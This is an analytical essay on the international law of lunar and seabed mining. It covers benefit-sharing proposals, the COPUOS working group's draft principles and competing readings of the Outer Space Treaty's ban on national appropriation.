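On the Moon, the system would require a company to map two ice fields of similar value and let an international body choose one. The company would send its machines to mine the other, pay a royalty on each tonne, and own the ice they extracted. Its title would be as complete as under American law and probably more useful abroad, because every member of the system would have agreed to it in advance.

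In April 2026, the US delegation in COPUOS called it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing benefits from resources that nobody has yet extracted and used on a large scale, according to McGill University's *After Artemis II*. Investors may also dislike sharing, because it lowers the return on a successful mine and the first lunar mines may have no profit to spare. But uncertain title costs money too. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) argued that agreed rules are necessary to attract the large investments needed on the Moon, and that most of the criticism of the Agreement is unjustified.

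Common ownership has not kept prospectors away from the seabed. By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But the Authority has yet to adopt rules for commercial mining, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that its council postponed them again that month. Worries about the ocean environment are a major reason for the delay, and more than 40 governments now oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the risks. The seabed therefore provides little evidence about whether a royalty deters miners, and better evidence that an international body can take decades to finish its rules.

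### What happens when one state goes its own way

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under the country's own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied that year to mine in international waters without the Authority's permission. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) later certified the firm's exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026. They allege that NOAA kept the relevant documents from the public, as one of the groups explains in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

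In November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both the exploration licence and the permit for commercial recovery, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Two of the company's subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, meanwhile hold exploration contracts from the Authority, so the corporate group is using the common-heritage system and the national alternative at the same time. Both subsidiaries are also suing the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) identifies their cases as the first contentious proceedings to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the convention's court for such disputes.

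The seabed regime is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a similar system on the Moon. It has most of the world's states as members, as well as staff, contracts and a court, but it cannot prevent one determined non-member from running its own licensing process. A lunar regime built on the Moon Agreement would begin with 17 members, none of them a major space power.

Its defenders can reply that acting outside a regime has consequences. Lawyers disagree about whether a non-member can acquire good title to nodules. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, sets that question aside and argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm in advance bind the United States anyway, as customary international law. If so, a state outside the regime can avoid sharing the proceeds but is still responsible for the damage. When fishing boats ignore the agreed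 rules, governments already turn them away and keep their catch off the market. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes treating unregulated seabed mining the same way.

Wang's remedy would work better at sea than on the Moon. A ship full of nodules has to dock somewhere, and a smelter has to buy the cargo. Platinum from an asteroid would face similar checks on its way to market, but lunar ice that a company turns into rocket fuel and burns in orbit would never pass through a port. Governments could still refuse to launch the company's missions, insure them or buy from it, though the United States can supply launches, insurance and customers at home.

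### Luxembourg's own advisers

Some of the best arguments against relying on national title come from Luxembourg, which grants it. Its Council of State (Conseil d'État) reviewed the government's space resources bill in April 2017. In *Projet de loi sur l'exploration et l'utilisation des ressources de l'espace* (2017), the Council accepted that the Outer Space Treaty does not expressly forbid private ownership of extracted material. But it found that the treaty does not address such ownership, that the question is not definitively settled, and that the bill therefore could not provide the legal certainty the government had promised investors.

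The bill's drafters had compared space mining with mining on Earth, where the law often separates ownership of minerals from ownership of the land above them. The Council doubted the comparison. A mine on Earth lies within a state's territory, and the miner's title comes from that state's sovereign power to grant it. No state is sovereign on the Moon, so no state has a comparable power there.

This is a good answer to the mining analogy, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with high-seas fishing, because no sovereign grants a crew its catch. A supporter of the bill could rely on the fishing comparison alone, and the case for the bill would be very little weaker.

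The Council's practical questions are harder to dismiss. It asked how Luxembourg could ensure that other states would recognise a title it had created. Luxembourg's operators would have to launch from foreign territory, perhaps land their cargo there, and sell much of it to foreign buyers, and any of the countries involved might confiscate it. The Council also asked how an operator could protect its site, since keeping others out might amount to the claim of sovereignty that the treaty forbids and would be hard to reconcile with the right of free access to all areas.

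The Council was nonetheless critical of the common heritage concept, which it considered vague and largely declaratory. It regarded the Moon Agreement, which Luxembourg never ratified, as a failure. It also thought that states had greatly weakened the concept as applied to the seabed, because the revised convention no longer referred to an equitable redistribution of wealth. This overstates the change, since the 1994 revision removed compulsory technology transfer and limits on production but kept the duty to share financial benefits equitably. Parliament passed the space bill in July 2017, and the Council agreed the next day that it needed no second vote.

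### Russia's objection to title

Russia attacks the national laws more directly. In its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, written for the COPUOS group drafting principles on space resources, it accepts that the Outer Space Treaty allows states to extract and use these resources but denies that extraction creates ownership. It argues that resources are an integral part of outer space and that a resource keeps its "unique natural extraterrestrial origin" even after a machine has removed it, unlike a resource mined on Earth.

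The argument that space resources belong to everyone because they come from space is weak. Meteorites come from space just as lunar soil does, and people buy and sell them every day. Russia could answer that nobody removed the meteorites from a celestial body, but that would be an objection to removal, which Russia says the treaty allows.

Russia also contends that no state's law can extend to territory outside its jurisdiction. But the American statute gives rights to American citizens and does not purport to govern lunar territory. States routinely regulate their own nationals and ships abroad, and the Outer Space Treaty requires them to supervise their companies in space. Russia's objection is correct only to the extent that foreign courts and operators need not respect an American title.

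A right to use space resources without a right to own them is at least coherent. It would let a state supply its own lunar base but prevent a commercial market in fuel, which suits Russia, whose space programme is almost entirely state-run. Russia also wants all countries to benefit, including those that invested nothing, and suggests considering an international body like the Seabed Authority.

Russia returned to the subject in a 2025 statement to the Legal Subcommittee, *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8*. It expressed particular concern about states that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals and establish "safety zones" around the sites they work. It warned that unilateral laws would fragment space law and make common rules much harder to agree later. Russia has urged COPUOS to treat the Moon Agreement as part of existing space law but has never joined the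 agreement. Benefit-sharing is now part of the working group's mandate, and the group is due to finish its principles in 2027.

### First come, first served after empire

Scholars who write from the standpoint of formerly colonised countries see an ugly history behind rules that reward the first taker. European empires took land and minerals under legal doctrines that treated both as open to whoever arrived with the power to hold them. These doctrines were neutral on paper, but only a few states had the ships to take advantage of them. Similarly, only a few states and companies now have the rockets to reach the Moon, and some of the countries that lack them are poor partly because they were colonised. Jakhu and colleagues also placed the search for lunar rules in the context of the colonisation of foreign lands "at a huge human cost".

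*A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation* (Badreddine, 2025) examines what newly independent states wanted from space law in the 1960s. In 1966 Tanzania's delegate thought the Outer Space Treaty should wait until COPUOS had made more progress on how states would use outer space. Some negotiators understood the ban on appropriation to put space under international control and rule out property rights and colonisation. Badreddine concludes that the treaty as drafted did not support mining, and that richer states have gradually bent its meaning through practice.

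Badreddine's most useful distinction is between two meanings of *res communis* (Latin for "a common thing") that lawyers often confuse. A thing can be common because anyone may take it, like fish in the open sea, or because humanity holds it jointly, in which case no one may take it merely by getting there first. Supporters of the extractor's title usually assume the first meaning. Badreddine prefers the second, which the Argentine lawyer Aldo Armando Cocca developed in the 1960s.

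Mining the Moon differs greatly from colonialism because the Moon has no inhabitants. Conquest and forced labour were the worst of colonialism, and a robot digging in an empty crater involves neither. The critics' case has to rest on the exclusion of latecomers, which is a smaller wrong but a real one if good sites are few. The order of arrival would hardly matter if easily reached ice were as plentiful as seawater, but Russia points out in its submission that suitable ground and accessible deposits may be limited.

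The governments concerned are also divided. Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and India in 2023, presumably because they expected more from taking part than from holding out for a share. Defenders of common heritage would say that weaker states often accept poor terms when the alternative is no influence at all. Private deals raise the same worry. *The real battle for the Moon's resources is here on Earth*, published in *The Interpreter* by Australia's Lowy Institute, warns that contracts signed before a market exists could settle how the Moon is governed and bring in "resource colonialism". NASA's purchase of lunar soil, though small, was a contract of this type.

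### The call for a moratorium

In November 2026 a group of researchers called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* that they believe moving too fast could irreversibly damage the lunar environment and obscure valuable scientific material. The Moon has no weather to cover a digger's tracks, and once a machine has melted old ice for fuel, nobody can study the layers it formed in.

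These reasons do not depend on who owns the Moon. Someone who thinks extractors should have full title could still want them to wait, just as a landowner may have to let archaeologists in before building. But the call for a pause fits common heritage well, because a shared inheritance includes what can be learned from it. The Moon Agreement also already requires its parties to avoid disrupting the lunar environment and lets them propose scientific preserves. A pause would also give states without rockets time to negotiate before others take the best sites.

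The cost of a pause depends on what miners want to extract. In ISS Tracker's *Avoiding a harmful lunar 'gold rush'*, an editorial, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford doubts that rare earths or platinum-group metals from the Moon could compete with supplies on Earth in the near future. If he is right, would-be exporters of lunar metal would lose almost nothing by waiting. Anyone who wants to make fuel from ice on the Moon would lose more, because every tonne produced there is one less to launch from Earth.

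## The view that extraction needs agreed international rules

Many governments accept that a company may own the ice it digs up, but object to each state setting the terms alone. They want states to agree first on common rules about who may dig where, for how long, and what those who dig owe to others. People can hold this view without believing, as supporters of common heritage do, that humanity already owns the Moon, though a government that prefers common heritage might well accept agreed rules as a compromise.

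### The Hague Building Blocks

The most complete sketch of such rules came from outside the United Nations. In 2016, officials, companies, academics and civil society organisations began meeting as The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group. In 2019 the group adopted "building blocks" for a future international framework, which it announced in *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group announces adoption*, a notice carried by Space Settlement Progress.

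Under the Building Blocks, an operator could acquire rights over extracted material, and over products made from it, through national law or agreements between states. The framework would help states recognise the rights that other states grant. This would address a practical objection from Luxembourg's Council of State, which had asked how the country could get others to respect a title it had created. Luxembourg could keep its law, and a buyer in another country would have more reason to rely on it.

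The more original proposal deals with the period before extraction, when a company has spent a great deal but owns nothing. It would give an operator a priority right, which is first claim to search for or extract resources in a limited area for a limited time, with both limits depending on the mission. The operator would enter its planned activity in an international registry, and other states would recognise the right. If a company registered a patch of crater floor for five years, for example, its rivals would have to dig elsewhere during that time. The company would own only what it extracted, and the rest would be open to others after the five years ended.

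The Council of State had also warned that keeping others off a site might amount to a forbidden claim of sovereignty. The Hague proposal reduces this problem because the right would expire and would depend on a system that states had set up together. This is a good answer among the states that join, but a state that stayed out would not have agreed to the system and could still insist on the treaty's free access to all areas.

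The Building Blocks call for much less benefit-sharing than the seabed regime does. States would promote wider participation through training, information exchange, joint ventures and perhaps an international fund, but nobody would have to pay a royalty. This makes the scheme easier for companies to accept but less attractive to countries without space programmes.

The Hague group had no authority to speak for governments, so governments decide how much influence its text has. The Netherlands has been the text's most direct advocate. At a debate in Vienna on 20 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript, the Dutch delegation recommended the Building Blocks to COPUOS as a starting point and asked for more work on priority rights, resource rights and registration to give operators enough legal certainty.

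### The working group in Vienna

COPUOS held informal consultations on space resources in 2021. In *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, Oosterveld and Campbell (2021) observed that plans for extraction were developing faster than international law. The committee then set up a working group. According to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page by the committee's secretariat, UNOOSA, the group must collect information, study the existing law and assess whether a further framework would help. It must also draft "initial recommended principles" and identify further work, which may include rules on benefit-sharing.

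The group is due to finish the principles by 2027, when its five-year workplan ends. COPUOS can then agree on them by consensus, and the General Assembly can adopt them, possibly as a resolution. Consensus means that any member can block a sentence, and COPUOS now has 110 members, according to the American delegation at the same session.

The workplan scheduled the drafting for 2026, but the group decided to start earlier. In March 2025, Steven Freeland, an Australian emeritus professor who now chairs the group, prepared the first text, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Part 1 contained ten principles on which Freeland saw a general common understanding, and Part 2 contained additions that some delegations wanted but that lacked such understanding.

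States negotiated over the text in May. In July Freeland and the vice-chair, Ayman Ahmed of Egypt, issued *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, which used different colors for the original wording, the changes from the meetings, and new proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. Updated drafts followed in October and December, and several more in April 2026, during and shortly after the Legal Subcommittee's annual session. At the session, Austria complained of "many brackets, many options" and urged the chairs to produce a bolder text.

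Freeland promised the subcommittee a consolidated version by early September and up to six further meetings before the next session, according to the United Nations transcript of the chair's report. To produce the consolidated text, Freeland selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives, according to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026). The working group held the first of these meetings on 24 September. States can still change the wording before the April 2027 session, but Ünüvar thinks these principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources.

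### What states would have to do

Principle 2 of the July 2025 draft largely restates the Outer Space Treaty's freedoms of use and access and its ban on national appropriation. The main disagreement is over the phrases in square brackets, which are still being negotiated. One would extend the ban to "any part of" outer space. Another, in the preamble, describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space", which is the Russian view. If both phrases survived, an opponent of private title could argue that lunar ice is part of outer space, that no state may appropriate any part of outer space, and that a state would be doing so if it let a company own the ice.

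Principle 9 covers authorisation and is more demanding than the treaty. A state would need a procedure for comprehensively reviewing a company's proposed activity, and the company could not start without approval. The treaty's duty of continuous supervision would remain. Luxembourg already has such a procedure. The United States still has no agency with clear power over mining, so it would find the principle awkward, even as a recommendation. Further bracketed wording would add an environmental impact assessment. In April 2026 Britain wanted more detail before supporting that idea, and Italy warned against burdensome requirements.

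Under Principle 7, states would tell the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, locations and results of their activities, and would share relevant scientific and technical data. Part 1 provides for this while an activity is under way, and an alternative in Part 2 would also require notice beforehand. Advance notice would let a second operator plan around the first, but it would also show rivals where a company expects to find good ice. The Hague group's priority rights would solve this problem, because a company could announce its site and reserve it at the same time. Neither the March nor the July draft includes priority rights, so a company would have good commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

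The principle on review allows states to revise the text through COPUOS as mining develops. Part 2 lists many subjects they might take up later, including benefit-sharing, a mechanism for licensing or coordinating mining, and ways to settle disputes. One bracketed item is "the determination and transfer of any ownership rights with respect to space resources". The principles might therefore leave open who owns extracted resources, even if they are completed on time.

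Neither of these drafts mentions AI or autonomous machines. No delegation raised the subject in the debate of 20 April either, although Australia described a rover it plans to send to the Moon. The omission matters most for authorisation, because a machine that chooses its own deposits after landing may do things that were not in the plan reviewed before launch. The state would still have a duty of continuous supervision, but the drafts do not specify how closely it would have to watch such a machine. They also set no limit on how fast resources can be extracted, though a provision in Part 2 would have states avoid depleting an area's resources.

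### The dispute over Principle 2(E)

Principle 2(E), a single sentence, is the closest the drafts come to addressing the ownership dispute. It provides that extracting these resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which is what Article II forbids. The wording matches the Artemis Accords, including the cautious "inherently". Freeland placed the sentence in Part 2 in March 2025, and it was still there in July with the same brackets.

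One bracketed phrase would make the sentence subject to other principles, including the two that repeat the ban on national appropriation. This would make the sentence circular and of little use, since extraction would not count as appropriation unless it breached the ban on appropriation. The other bracketed phrase would extend the sentence to the "utilization" of resources as well as their extraction. Utilization would clearly cover using ice for fuel, and a supporter of private title would argue that it also covers selling the ice.

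Russia could accept the literal wording of 2(E), since it does not mention ownership and Russia has already conceded that the treaty allows states to extract and use resources. Russia is presumably concerned about how other governments would use it. In April 2026 the Russian delegation told the Legal Subcommittee that national laws allowing companies to appropriate space resources violate Article II. If COPUOS adopted 2(E), defenders of those laws could cite a text that Russia had agreed to, which they cannot do with the Accords.

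The United States goes well beyond 2(E). In the debate of 20 April, its delegation argued that Article II does not stop states, or the private entities they license, from owning resources they have removed from their place. A government that holds this view does not need 2(E) to justify its own law, but 2(E) would mainly give it evidence that other governments agree with half of its argument.

Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that in October 2025 the sentence was still a "possible additional" principle without a common understanding. China later tried a different approach, telling the April 2026 session that it had submitted an informal paper with new draft text on how to balance the freedom to use resources against the ban on appropriation. COPUOS has not adopted 2(E) in any form, and the September 2026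 consolidation cannot settle the matter while its wording is open to negotiation.

### What governments want from the principles

Governments disagree about ownership, and they also want different things from the UN process. The United States sees potential benefits in a short, general and non-binding set of principles, with the Accords as a starting point, and plans to base its proposals on early demonstration missions. Luxembourg asked delegations to be flexible so that everyone could support the result, and offered to discuss what should follow the working group. It can be patient because its own law has been in force since 2017.

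Although China has not joined the Accords, it expects the principles to give countries important guidance. It wants stronger provisions on benefit-sharing and scientific investigation, and it suggested exploring a registration system for operations. Such a system could come to resemble the Hague registry, but China did not propose that registration give any right to a site.

India spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. The coalition was concerned about national laws that allow the exploitation of celestial bodies, and wanted an approach that did not unfairly disadvantage developing countries. It also raised the possibility of an international instrument to define and guide commercial activities. It asked for the discussions to take place in formal sessions, with interpretation into every official UN language. This matters because a small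 delegation can easily lose track of a text that changes in informal meetings.

Some developing countries individually went further. Iran (2026) called for an eventual "comprehensive and legally binding framework". Chile proposed institutional arrangements, drawing on the law of the sea, to let countries with the capacity for space mining take part. South Africa accepted that national laws may regulate a country's own operators, but denied that they can settle questions that states still dispute.

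Germany's position shows that wealthy countries can also want common rules. It described outer space as a global commons, a term that President Trump's 2020 order had expressly rejected, and called an international framework developed in COPUOS "essential". It thought that limited use of resources for a mission's own purposes had a sound basis in the treaty, but that broader activities raised important legal questions.

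The strongest proposal for oversight is in the July 2025 draft, and came from a member whom Freeland and Ahmed do not name. Under the heading "Control", states would keep resource activities under their control, monitor whether their national operators complied with international law, and "consider establishing a special international body" to ensure compliance. Russia has asked for similar measures. In April 2026 it called for mechanisms to monitor the exploration and use of space resources, and it had earlier suggested considering a body like the International Seabed Authority.

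The wording is weaker than the heading, since states could consider such a body without ever creating one. It would still be hard to reconcile with another unattributed proposal in the same draft, which would replace the preamble and the review principle. That proposal cites the Accords with approval, offers predictability to companies that want to invest, and lets states choose whether to apply the principles. Under a third proposal, states would promote technology transfer and explore ways to share benefits under UN auspices. Britain replied in April that any transfer of technology must be voluntary and mutually agreed.

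### Whether non-binding principles change anything

The working group is drafting recommendations, and a state that ignored them would not break international law. To make this clear, Britain asked the group to replace "shall" with "should" throughout, and joined Australia and Canada in proposing a preamble clause stating that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. If someone took a company's stored ice, the company could not win a case on the principles alone. Ukraine considers non-binding instruments useful in general, but warned the same session that relying on them heavily causes problems with interpretation, enforcement and conflicts with binding rules.

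The history of space law is more encouraging. The Outer Space Treaty grew out of a non-binding declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, by Israel, finds another precedent in the UN negotiations on remote sensing, which means observing the Earth from satellites. Some states wanted a veto over pictures of their territory. The principles of 1986 gave them no veto, but recommended that they have access to the data on reasonable terms. The United States, which had a large satellite industry, made a similar rule binding in 1992, when Congress required private American operators, as a condition of their licences, to offer foreign governments the unenhanced data on their own territory on reasonable terms.

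More recently, Malaysia told the Legal Subcommittee that the institutions under its new space law keep national activities in line with the non-binding UN guidelines on space debris and long-term sustainability. Canada cited a 2013 General Assembly resolution on what national space laws should contain, and suggested that COPUOS might prepare similar guidance for mining. A COPUOS delegate interviewed in Open Lunar's *Inside COPUOS* says that principles gradually turn into guidelines and best practices, which then shape national rules and leave less room for rival interpretations.

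These precedents support the middle position less on ownership than on other points. Every satellite operator has an interest in less debris, and the owner of a picture loses little by sharing it. A state could adopt the draft principles on licensing, notice and supervision for similar reasons, since it would benefit if other states' machines were predictable. But a government that believes its companies already own what they extract has little to gain from a recommendation that they share it, and would probably prefer wording vague enough to leave its law alone.

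Vague wording would also favour the countries that legislated early. *Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence of Customary International Law?* (Ünüvar, 2022) describes a cycle in which international law supplies loose principles, national laws give them a specific meaning, and that meaning is then put forward internationally to gain legitimacy. If COPUOS adopts principles that avoid the question of title to extracted resources, other countries will still be able to copy the American and Luxembourg answers.

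Brazil's recently adopted space law provides for the possibility of resource activities, but its delegation told a meeting in April 2026 that the government would not regulate them in detail without a broad international understanding. Saudi Arabia told the same meeting that it had already drafted rules on exploring for and using space resources and was putting them out for public consultation.

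## Does the ban on national appropriation cover extracted material?

Any government that drafts a space mining law, as Saudi Arabia has, must first decide what Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. If the ban on national appropriation covers only the ground of a celestial body, a state can recognise a company's title to ice it has extracted. If the ban also covers extracted ice, laws that grant such title breach the treaty, however carefully the government supervises the mission.

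Lawyers use the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 to interpret the ban on national appropriation. The convention came after the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States has never ratified it. But its rules on interpretation restate older customary law, so they apply to both the treaty and the United States, as Gawronski explains in *Where No Law Has Gone Before*.

Article 31 of the convention requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the drafting history, either to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31 or to choose one when Article 31 leaves the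 text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

Gawronski stresses that the elements of Article 31 have no order of priority. An interpreter moves back and forth between them, so fifty years of state conduct can matter as much as the treaty's wording. This gives states a reason to act in ways that support their preferred interpretation, as the United States has tried to do.

### What the words protect

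On the narrow reading, Article II's ban applies only to territory. States once gained land by claiming sovereignty over it or by occupying it, so "any other means" most naturally refers to other ways of gaining land. Soil in a container is no longer part of the Moon, so owning it does not appropriate territory.

On the broad reading, the ban covers extracted material because the Moon consists of its rock and ice. A state that lets its companies carry that material away and keep it is therefore appropriating the Moon piece by piece, and the ban's phrase "any other means" is wide enough to include this.

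The ordinary meaning of the words does not settle whether the broad or narrow reading is right. People can appropriate a field or a bucket of soil, and "national appropriation" is hardly used outside space law. The grammar slightly favours the narrow reading, though. "Any other means" adds to the forbidden methods but not to what Article II protects, which is still "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies". Anyone defending the broad reading therefore has to show that a scoop of soil still counts as part of a celestial body after a machine removes it. This is difficult for a scoop of soil but much easier for a small asteroid that a company consumes entirely, because nothing is left for anyone else to use.

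The context includes Article I. The good-faith rule requires an interpreter to give every provision some effect, which strengthens the argument based on Article I's freedom of use. Supporters of the narrow reading can also rely on the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an international court held that restrictions on a state's freedom to act cannot be presumed.

Those who read the ban broadly reply that Article I also requires the use of space to benefit all countries, and that this requirement has little effect if one company can empty a deposit and keep the proceeds. But this is mainly an argument about Article I, since a state that shared nothing might breach its duty to benefit others without having appropriated anything.

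Most countries accept that they must share some of the benefits of space, but those with space programmes largely decide for themselves what to share. In 1996 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on sharing these benefits that leaves states free to decide how they take part in international cooperation. Gawronski reports that the United States has cited its free weather and GPS data as a way of meeting the obligation.

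The treaty's purpose could support either reading. Su bases the narrow reading on the aim of preventing conflict over territorial claims. Gawronski worries that a first-come rule for minerals could also cause conflict, because many countries would resent being left out of a boom. Both risks are probably real, and a treaty meant to keep the peace could sensibly address either.

The Moon Agreement is the closest thing to a later agreement on what the ban means. It repeats the ban on appropriation but also plans for the exploitation of resources, so its negotiators cannot have thought that all exploitation was appropriation. This is useful evidence for the narrow reading, but few parties to the Outer Space Treaty have joined the Moon Agreement.

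### What the drafters left for later

The drafters of Article II took it almost word for word from a 1963 General Assembly declaration and debated it very little. In 1966, however, a French delegate questioned how far the ban was compatible with "effective exploration and exploitation", according to the record that Gawronski cites. Another French delegate asked whether "use" covered activities such as extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate replied that a treaty could deal only with the problems of its own time, and that it would be unwise to make rules for situations nobody could yet judge.

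The best evidence for the broad reading is a statement by Belgium's delegate, who noted that several delegations understood non-appropriation to rule out private property titles as well as sovereignty. Apparently no one disagreed. This counts against the view that Article II concerns only states. But the delegate did not specify what kind of property he meant, and the remark could easily refer to private ownership of a crater, which most supporters of the narrow reading also reject.

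The negotiators knew that minerals might become an issue and chose not to deal with them. The drafting history therefore supports neither side's claim that the treaty already answers the question.

### Fish, nodules and mines on land

The fishing comparison relies on the fact that no state can claim sovereignty over the high seas, yet fishers own what they catch. But Article II is worded more broadly than the high seas rule in the 1982 law of the sea convention, because Article II forbids appropriation by any means. The comparison therefore shows only that the narrow reading is workable.

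The seabed provisions of the same convention are closer in wording. Article 137 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over the international seabed "or its resources", and forbids both states and private persons from appropriating any part of it. The negotiators named resources because they wanted to protect them. The ban in the Outer Space Treaty, written fifteen years earlier, does not mention resources, which gives the narrow reading some support.

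States were already arguing about the seabed before that regime existed. Su cites Deepsea Ventures, an American company that claimed exclusive rights to mine a deposit of nodules in the 1970s. The US State Department refused to recognise exclusive rights to the site, but maintained that mining was a freedom of the high seas. The US takes a very similar position on the Moon today.

Many other governments disagreed. In 1969 the General Assembly had declared that states and persons must refrain from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime was in place. The Assembly has never adopted an equivalent for the Moon. Opponents of lunar mining therefore have less to rely on than opponents of seabed mining did, although Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states.

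Mining on national land is the weakest of the three comparisons because, as Luxembourg's Council of State pointed out, a miner there gets title from a state that has sovereignty over the land.

### The owners of the Moon rocks

Four countries have brought material back from the Moon or from asteroids, and each has treated it as its own.

| Country | Mission and source | Reached Earth | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
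| United States | Apollo, Moon | 1969–1972 | 382 kg |
| United States | OSIRIS-REx, asteroid Bennu | 2023 | 122 g |
| Soviet Union | Luna 16, 20 and 24, Moon | 1970–1976 | About 300 g |
| Japan | Hayabusa, asteroid Itokawa | 2010 | Less than 1 mg |
| Japan | Hayabusa2, asteroid Ryugu | 2020 | 5.4 g |
| China | Chang'e 5, Moon | 2020 | 1.73 kg |
| China | Chang'e 6, Moon | 2024 | 1.94 kg |

These countries share the material as an owner would. NASA lends samples for research, teaching and display, and expects borrowers to return what they do not use up. When Congress confirmed in 2012 that early astronauts owned the equipment they had kept as souvenirs, it excluded lunar material. China also lends its samples, and in 2025 it approved loans of Chang'e 5 material to institutions in six countries, including the United States. An American university that borrows Chinese lunar soil is not disputing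 China's right to control it.

Gifts are better evidence of ownership than loans, because a state can only give away what it owns. Gawronski counts 135 countries that received fragments of a rock from the last Apollo mission, and 86 of them were parties to the Outer Space Treaty in 2018. One fragment, stolen from Honduras, was the subject of a 2003 American court case, *United States v. One Lucite Ball Containing Lunar Material*. The judge recognised it as Honduran national property after the American gift. If the other recipients also regard their fragments as property, a majority of the treaty's parties have accepted that a state can own a piece of the Moon. But accepting a small display piece from a friendly government is weak evidence of a legal position, and few of the recipients probably thought about Article II.

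Private ownership has much less evidence behind it. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny lunar fragments brought back by Luna 16 for $442,500, and they sold again in 2018 for $855,000. The Soviet Union had given them to the widow of Sergei Korolev, the former head of its space programme. The auctions have little value as precedent, because only conduct attributable to a state counts as practice under a treaty, and neither Moscow nor Washington is known to have approved the sales. The original gift, however, was the act of a state. By giving the fragments to a private person, the Soviet Union acted as though she could own them, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's present view that extraction creates no ownership.

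In a second auction, in 2017, Sotheby's sold a bag containing traces of Moon dust for $1.8 million, after NASA had lost a lawsuit over it. The sale does little to show whether extracted material can be owned, because the lawsuit concerned who had lawfully bought the bag. NASA did not ask the court to decide whether anyone could own lunar dust.

### From science to commerce

Gawronski concludes from the samples that states agree governments can own extracted minerals, at least for science, education and goodwill, but have not agreed that a private company can own them for commercial purposes. Governments do accept private, commercial use of orbital positions, but those positions can be reused once a satellite leaves, whereas burning lunar ice uses it up.

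That difference explains why states might want stricter rules for minerals, but the wording of Article II does not easily support it. The article forbids *national* appropriation, and a government that keeps 382 kilograms of Moon rock seems closer to that than a company that sells 500 grams. If the government's ownership is lawful, material cannot remain part of the Moon forever just because it came from there. The samples are therefore strong evidence against the broadest reading of the ban.

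A more modest version of the argument is still defensible. It holds that taking small amounts for science is lawful but mining for profit is not. This has some support in the text of the Outer Space Treaty, because Article I protects scientific investigation separately from use. The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which Su also cites, makes the same distinction by prohibiting all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. Geologists take rocks home from Antarctica every year, and nobody treats this as permission to mine there.

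But states wrote the Antarctic rule down, and the Outer Space Treaty contains nothing similar. Without a written rule, the boundary between research and commercial extraction would be hard to police. The International Court of Justice faced a comparable problem when it ruled in 2014 on Australia's challenge to Japan's scientific whaling. The court held that selling the meat did not by itself make the hunt unscientific, but it examined whether the number of whales killed was reasonable for the stated research, and ruled against Japan. A court could apply the same test to a "research" mission that returned fifty tonnes of platinum, but it would have more difficulty finding words in Article II that make the mission's purpose relevant.

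### A dollar's worth of lunar soil

NASA's 2020 offer to buy lunar soil was an attempt to extend the precedent from science to trade. The agency had little practical use for a few hundred grams of soil that might never leave the Moon. Jim Bridenstine, who led NASA at the time, said he wanted to establish a norm that companies can extract resources in compliance with the Outer Space Treaty.

NASA signed four contracts that December. Lunar Outpost, a Colorado company, asked for $1. The Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary asked for $5,000 each, and Masten Space Systems of California asked for $15,000. NASA agreed to pay 10% on signing, 10% at launch and the remaining 80% on delivery.

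NASA hoped to complete the purchases by 2024, but five years after the contracts were signed, all three attempts to fulfill them had failed and the agency had received no soil. Masten went bankrupt in 2022. ispace's first lander crashed in April 2023, and its second, which carried the Luxembourg subsidiary's rover, crashed in June 2025. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the surface in March 2025 aboard another company's lander, which toppled over and trapped it inside.

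The contracts may still count as practice. Gawronski notes that an official commitment to act can qualify, and NASA committed itself to treating companies as owners who could sell. In 2022, Japan licensed ispace's first mission under its new resources law, so at least two governments have formally approved a sale of lunar material. But practice must also be fairly constant, and it carries more weight when it is clear and states repeat it. The four contracts are small, come from one agency and have led to no deliveries, so they are weak support for a rule about industrial mining.

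### Whether some states can settle it for the rest

Under Article 31, later practice must show that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. Not every party has to act, because silence can count as acceptance when another party's conduct calls for a response. This helps the case for state ownership of samples, because the United States has openly claimed to own its Moon rocks for more than fifty years without opposition from other states.

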